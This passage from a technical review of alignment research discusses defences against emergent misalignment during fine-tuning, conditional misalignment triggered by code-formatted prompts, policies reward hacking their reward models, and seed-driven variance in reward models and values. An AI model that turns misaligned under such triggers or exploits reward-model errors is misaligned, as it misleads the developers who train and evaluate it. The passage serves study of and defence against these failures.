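However, the 0.84 measures only how similarly the models arrange the values relative to one another, so it does not establish that they behave similarly. Suppose that training on candour changes thoroughness, fairness and kindness by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in one model and by 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 in another. Thoroughness changes most and kindness least in both models, but only the first model changes noticeably.

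Some of the spread may also come from the data. A response that is clearly more honest than its alternative may often be more thorough too, in which case the labels reward both values. The experiment does not separate this effect from any tendency of the model to connect the two, which would require pairs that differ in honesty but match on the other values.

The same representations help predict how firmly a model holds a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 64 sets of six values each, then added to the conversation a reply that violated the values and asked the model to continue. Models trained on sets whose values had similar representations returned to those values more often (correlation 0.43). A developer might therefore do better to train a coherent disposition than a collection of unrelated rules, and midtraining documents are one way to choose that disposition.

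### Defences during training and their costs

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences meant to let a model learn a narrow task without changing its behaviour more broadly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They wanted a defence to preserve even this harmful narrow behaviour, since that shows whether it only stops the behaviour from spreading to other areas.

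One defence penalised KL divergence from the original model. Another, interleaving, mixed 5 per cent ordinary helpful examples into the training data. An improved version of interleaving selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. Persona steering added an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training would do less to build that direction into the weights. The last column of the table gives accuracy after separate training on arithmetic with redefined operators, and the other columns average the results over the four harmful datasets.

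| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain | Incoherent answers, general questions | Redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 38.2% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 38.5% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 39.2% |

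The KL penalty prevented most of the spread but also much of the narrow learning, and it stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic altogether. This is probably because the researchers calculated the divergence on the fine-tuning examples, so the penalty opposed the change that the examples were meant to teach. The arithmetic was an extreme test, however, and on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, the penalty slightly improved accuracy. On-policy training also tends to keep a model close to its starting point, but by sampling from the model itself rather than adding a penalty.

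Persona steering did well in SFT but badly in reinforcement learning. GRPO raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent, but accuracy fell to 38 per cent when the evil direction was added at the strength used for SFT. Interleaving caused no such loss. Most scores in the comparison come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

*BLOCK-EM* describes a more targeted defence that constrains a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning. The defence reduced emergent misalignment by up to 97 per cent without harming the target task, but the misalignment returned after prolonged training. The evidence suggests that the model began relying on other features or layers.

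Interleaving has a less visible drawback, which is that the added examples can create a new ambiguity. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt required answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 per cent, although the questions were still unrelated to programming. The mixture ruled out "behave badly everywhere", but it still fitted both "write insecure code" and "behave badly whenever the prompt looks like code". Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful examples also left some misalignment of this kind.

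*ContextLift* (2026) reports the same problem with harmful advice. General interleaved data reduced misalignment to between 1.9 and 5.6 per cent, but adding one sentence that mentioned the training domain raised it to 18.9 per cent for security, 41.9 for law and 58.2 for medicine. Including the safe examples twice did not help. Safe examples that began with a sentence describing a situation did help, particularly when the situation came from the fine-tuning domain. They teach the model that such a sentence is no reason to misbehave, much as a conflict pair teaches a reward model which of two features matters.

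Whether interleaving appears to work also depends on the evaluation prompts. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement between earlier results to prompt length, since longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. To find out whether a defence has produced a narrow rule, a developer therefore has to vary the prompts along the features that the training examples share, including length, format and subject.

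## What repeated runs with different random seeds show

A developer can fix the data, the loss, the order of stages and the starting model and still get a different policy from each run, because training has random elements. In pretraining, the seed usually determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. In fine-tuning, it determines the order of the examples and the initial values of any new parameters, such as a reward model's output layer or the matrices that LoRA adds. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which responses the policy samples, so two runs soon train on different texts.

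Developers have no reason to prefer one random seed to another. If two runs that differ only in their seed produce models with different values, the rest of the training recipe did not determine those values.

### The nested design

Varying the seed at only one stage can hide most of the variation. In a nested design, researchers pretrain several models with different seeds, then fine-tune each several times. The invented figures below give the percentage of dilemmas about secrets in which each of nine such models advises keeping the secret. All nine are equally accurate on held-out preference pairs.

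| Pretraining run | Fine-tuning seed 1 | Fine-tuning seed 2 | Fine-tuning seed 3 | Mean | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 64 | 60 | 60 | 16 |
| B | 66 | 71 | 70 | 69 | 7 |
| C | 54 | 61 | 56 | 57 | 13 |

Let y_ijk be the score on the kth test of the jth model fine-tuned from pretraining run i. Then

y_ijk = μ + a_i + b_ij + e_ijk

where μ is the overall average, a_i is the effect of the pretraining run and b_ij is the effect of the fine-tuning run. The last term is sampling noise, the amount by which a model's score changes when it takes the same test again. If the three effects are independent, their variances add up:

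Var(y) = σ_P² + σ_F² + σ_S²

The variance within the rows averages 12 and comes from both fine-tuning and sampling noise. If repeated tests of a single model have a variance of 3, fine-tuning accounts for the other 9. The three row means have a variance of 39, but 4 of that (a third of 12) comes from the variance within the rows, so pretraining accounts for 35. Pretraining therefore contributes 74 per cent of the total variance of 47, fine-tuning 19 per cent and sampling noise 6 per cent.

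A developer who fine-tuned only run A would see scores between 56 and 64 and would not learn that models from run B average 69. Fine-tuning each pretrained model once would give scores of 56, 66 and 54, but the developer couldn't tell whether pretraining or fine-tuning caused the spread.

Three pretraining runs give only a very rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. The row means have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and if the effects follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 3 to 39 points. With five runs and the same standard deviation, the interval would run from about 4 to 18 points.

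Sampling noise can be large too. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, with a number called the temperature setting how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the effect on fixed models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Refusal decisions flipped between samples at a rate of 7.8 per cent at temperature 0, where the choice should be nearly deterministic, and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. A single answer agreed with the verdict from several answers 92.5 per cent of the time.

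Repeating a test reduces this noise but doesn't measure variation between training runs. To measure that, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new seeds and always took the model's most likely token. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

### Twenty-five reward models from the same preferences

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) applied the nested design to preference learning. Several of them had also worked on the original study of underspecification. The team pretrained the T5 language model from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. One task used preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and another used the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF.

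To test the reward models in use, the researchers had a policy write 16 responses to each prompt, then picked the one each reward model scored highest. The last two columns of the table show how often two reward models scored the same response highest. Random picks would agree 6 per cent of the time.

| Task and model size | Accuracy on held-out pairs (± standard deviation) | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
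|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with nearly equal accuracy picked different responses more than half the time when their pretraining seeds differed. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, but the gap shrank as the models got larger, from 25 to 17 percentage points on summaries and from 21 to 11 on helpfulness. In the largest models, changing only the fine-tuning seed led to a different choice more than 40% of the time.

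Exact agreement is a demanding test, because two reward models may differ only over which of two nearly equal responses is better. The models disagree less when their scores are compared. When the largest summary models picked the best of 64 responses, the picked response scored 2.21 points above an average one under the picking model, 1.96 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 under models with a different pretraining seed. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the picking model or its pretraining run.

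Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. As a policy was trained against one of them, the rank correlation between their scores for its responses fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had been pretrained with different seeds.

### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. The variance decomposition shows how much. Suppose each model's error on a response has a part common to all the models, with variance σ_C², as well as parts due to its pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The average of k models then has an error variance of

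σ_C² + (σ_P² + σ_F²)/k if every member has its own pretraining seed

σ_C² + σ_P² + σ_F²/k if the members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds

With the invented variances of 35 and 9, a single model has an error variance of 44 on top of σ_C². Five models with separate pretraining seeds reduce this to 8.8, while five that share one pretraining run reduce it only to 36.8.

Preference data do not determine the constant added to a reward model's scores for each prompt. This is harmless for a single model, but if the members of an ensemble have different constants, the median or lowest of their scores means little. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulled the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

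The results followed the expected order. A larger reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with summaries from the policy before any selection. It scored the selected summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent when the choice used the average of five models with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0 per cent when the five models had different pretraining seeds.

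The differences were greater in reinforcement learning, where a policy has more opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). On the helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the judge's average score from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained against single models. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with the fine-tuning ensemble and from 1.75 to 1.22 with the pretraining ensemble. The judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Scores from a second judge that was not trained on those preferences showed more reward hacking.

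Even the pretraining ensemble did not remove the common error, σ_C². On the helpfulness task, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the data were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists when it was trained with the ensemble or with any of three of the five individual reward models. On a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. On a third, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all members of the ensemble extrapolated from the data in the same direction, so their agreement did not reveal the error.

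### Ten reward scores from one Gemma model

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so pairs gave widely different scores to the same answer. But the ten had much more in common than the models from the nested experiment. The researchers first trained one reward model built on Gemma-2B-IT until its loss reached 0.3. They then froze the language model, added nine output layers beside the first, and trained all ten on the same batches, so the nine new layers differed only in their initial weights.

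On four benchmark sets, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged above 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Some of this may be harmless. Suppose that each layer's reward is a rescaled and shifted version of a common one:

r_i(x, y) = s_i · r(x, y) + c_i(x)

The shift c_i(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Banerjee and colleagues found that the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses also varied a good deal, so shifts can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't rule out differences in scale, though. If s_i is 1 for one layer and 3 for another, a gap of 2 in the common reward becomes 2 in one and 6 in the other, even though both layers rank the responses in the same order. A developer could compensate by adjusting β. Counting how often the layers rank two responses in opposite orders would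 distinguish real disagreement from differences in scale.

The short training may also explain part of the spread. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the Adam optimiser can move each weight by only about 0.02 in the 2,060 steps, so the new layers may have kept much of their random starting values. Longer training would reduce the resulting differences between runs in any direction that the data constrain.

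The researchers propose to use the disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the KL penalty has the same strength for every response. Their variance-aware version multiplies it by σ²(y), the variance of the reward estimates for that response:

maximise over π: E_{y∼π} [ r̂(y) − σ²(y) · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

Training then requires stronger evidence to raise the probability of a response whose reward is uncertain. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. The first has an estimated reward of 2 with a variance of 4, and the second has an estimated reward of 1 with a variance of 1. The best policy produces the first response 73 per cent of the time under an ordinary penalty of strength 1, but only 33 per cent under the variance-aware penalty.

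The paper also gives a closed form in which π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( r̂(y)/(βσ²(y)) ). This is not quite the solution when variances differ, because it omits a term that comes from requiring the probabilities to sum to one. In the example, the formula gives 38 per cent. It would also make the policy depend on the undetermined constant for each prompt, whereas the objective does not.

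For a simplified version with a quadratic constraint, Banerjee and colleagues prove that variance-aware optimisation is no more likely than ordinary optimisation to leave the policy worse than the reference. The proof assumes that the errors for different responses are independent, so it doesn't cover shared errors like those that produced the lists.

They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method and scored them with a larger reward model. The variance of the average reward across policies fell from 0.076 with the ordinary method to 0.012 with theirs, while the mean barely changed (0.31 and 0.34). The share of policies that did worse than the reference fell from 29 to 5 per cent. But the ordinary method used a penalty of strength 1, while the variances that set the new penalty averaged above 4 on the benchmark responses. A uniformly stronger penalty would also have kept the policies closer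 together, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of varying the penalty between responses.

### Seeds in fine-tuning and DPO

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two ordinary instruction datasets without safety-related questions. They repeated each combination with five fine-tuning seeds, changing nothing else. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this score in every combination. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through one dataset, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

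That range seems to include sampling noise, since the researchers discuss it in connection with tests at temperature 0.7. With 440 requests, noise alone would typically produce a range of up to about 0.05 among five identical models, and the largest of many such ranges will usually be wider than is typical. Fraser and colleagues distinguish repeatability, which they measure by testing one model several times, from reproducibility, which requires training it again. The scores still differed at temperature 0, where the researchers attribute any remaining variation to the training seed. These models were trained with SFT, so the result is only indirect evidence about preference training.

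*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B with DPO using four seeds. After 1,000 steps, the margins by which the policy favoured the chosen responses were 785, 2,219, 152 and 348. The margin grew in every run, as one would expect when labels are unanimous and the loss always falls as the margin grows, but how far it grew was unpredictable. A margin of 152 already fits a typical pair almost perfectly, so the loss is nearly the same there as at 2,219.

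The random seed has a smaller effect on measures closer to values. Itzhak and colleagues found that the strength of cognitive biases varied slightly more between fine-tuning seeds than factual knowledge did. Liu and colleagues ran three seeds in the OpinionQA experiments, and DPO generally reduced the variation between them.

### Differences hidden in the pretrained model

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that pretraining seeds matter, but not what differs between the pretrained models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied this in a setting small enough to repeat 278 times. They trained six-layer Transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only each city's code, never its coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task, calculating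 the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test examples combined cities from both groups.

The pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. The median model scored 89 per cent on unmixed examples, so accuracy on those examples did not show which models would generalise.

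The researchers also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Accuracy on the mixed test varied much less between fine-tuning seeds than between pretraining seeds, except in models near the boundary between success and failure.

To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activations on ordinary pretraining text. They kept training the models to match those activations during fine-tuning, after which the two scored 28 and 27 per cent on the mixed test. Training them to reproduce the good model's outputs instead brought their predictions closer to the good model's, but they scored only about 7 per cent. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers before fine-tuning and still learn different things from it. The similar-looking models that lost different amounts of refusal under identical DPO fit this pattern, though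 Yang and Park's task involved geometry, not values.

### Equal averages and different answers

An average score can hide much of the variation between runs. The company's two models in the opening example both matched 72 per cent of held-out labels. They would never disagree with each other on this set if they got the same pairs wrong, but would disagree on 56 per cent of it if they got entirely different pairs wrong. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 40 per cent.

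Averages can also hide differences between seeds in tests of values. Suppose a model trained with one seed advises keeping secrets between relatives but revealing them at work, and a model trained with another seed advises the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of dilemma, each model advises keeping half the secrets. A variance decomposition of that average would attribute no variance to the seed, even though the seed changed the advice in every case.

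The remedy is to decompose the variance separately for each prompt and then average the results, which takes many more samples. With 20 answers to a prompt, the estimated rate of a given answer can have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a researcher has to subtract the sampling noise before comparing models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models prompt by prompt and found that the set of prompts a model refuses depends far more on its pretraining run than on its post-training seed.

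### Comparisons of methods based on single runs

If two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8 per cent on school mathematics over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Two runs of DPO would therefore often differ by 3 points, and a gap between single runs of two methods would have to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from this variation.

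Comparing many methods makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Suppose 19 variants of DPO are no better than the original and their scores vary as much between runs. If each ran once, the best would on average score 4.2 points above DPO's mean. The study compared 19 variants with DPO, using five seeds each. The top variant led by 4.1 points, but none was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

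Running more seeds at one model size doesn't show how methods will rank at another. SimPO had the lowest score of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the highest at 7 billion. Repeated runs can also mislead if the seed has no effect. A bug in the project's software gave every seed the same data order, so repeated supervised runs were identical and the variation appeared to be zero.

Researchers can compare two methods more precisely by pairing runs that use the same seed and taking the difference within each pair, which cancels variation common to both methods. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a new method beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on three seeds. The paper reports the seed used during development separately, which avoids counting a run on which the researchers may have tuned the method. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained models to describe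 their own internal activations, DPO's gain over SFT was much larger than how much that gain varied across five seeds.

A single training run per condition can support a claim about a large effect, but it is weak evidence for a small one. A confidence interval calculated from those runs doesn't solve this, because it can't include variation between training runs. The replication of the cheese experiment has this problem, since each model had one seed and many of the interactions were below 10 points.

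### Larger models and direct measures of values

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens, and the budget allowed extra seeds for only one configuration. Most evidence on how seeds affect pretraining therefore comes from small models and may not apply to large ones.

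The existing evidence is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training mostly followed the same course, apart from some outlying runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds. Much of the variation remained when the researchers fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights.

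Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed, but the evidence is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smallest models' never did. But these predictions were on ordinary text, which is like the training data, and underspecified models agree on such data by definition. Among the reward models with different pretraining seeds, those with 3 billion parameters agreed on their top choice no more often than those with 220 million on summaries, and only slightly more often on helpfulness.

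There is even less evidence on values. The nested experiments described here measured reward scores, geometry and refusal, while the experiments on opinions and cognitive biases varied only the later seeds. The BERT experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closest to a nested test of a value, but it measured only reliance on gender stereotypes.

Researchers could already run a small test of this kind without repeating pretraining, because van der Wal and colleagues released the models from their repeated pretraining runs. They could train each model on the same preference pairs with several seeds, then compare the answers to each of a set of dilemmas. A developer of a frontier model usually has one finished pretraining run and can repeat only the later stages. The measured spread in answers would then omit the variation between pretraining runs, which was the larger part of the variation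 in most of these experiments.
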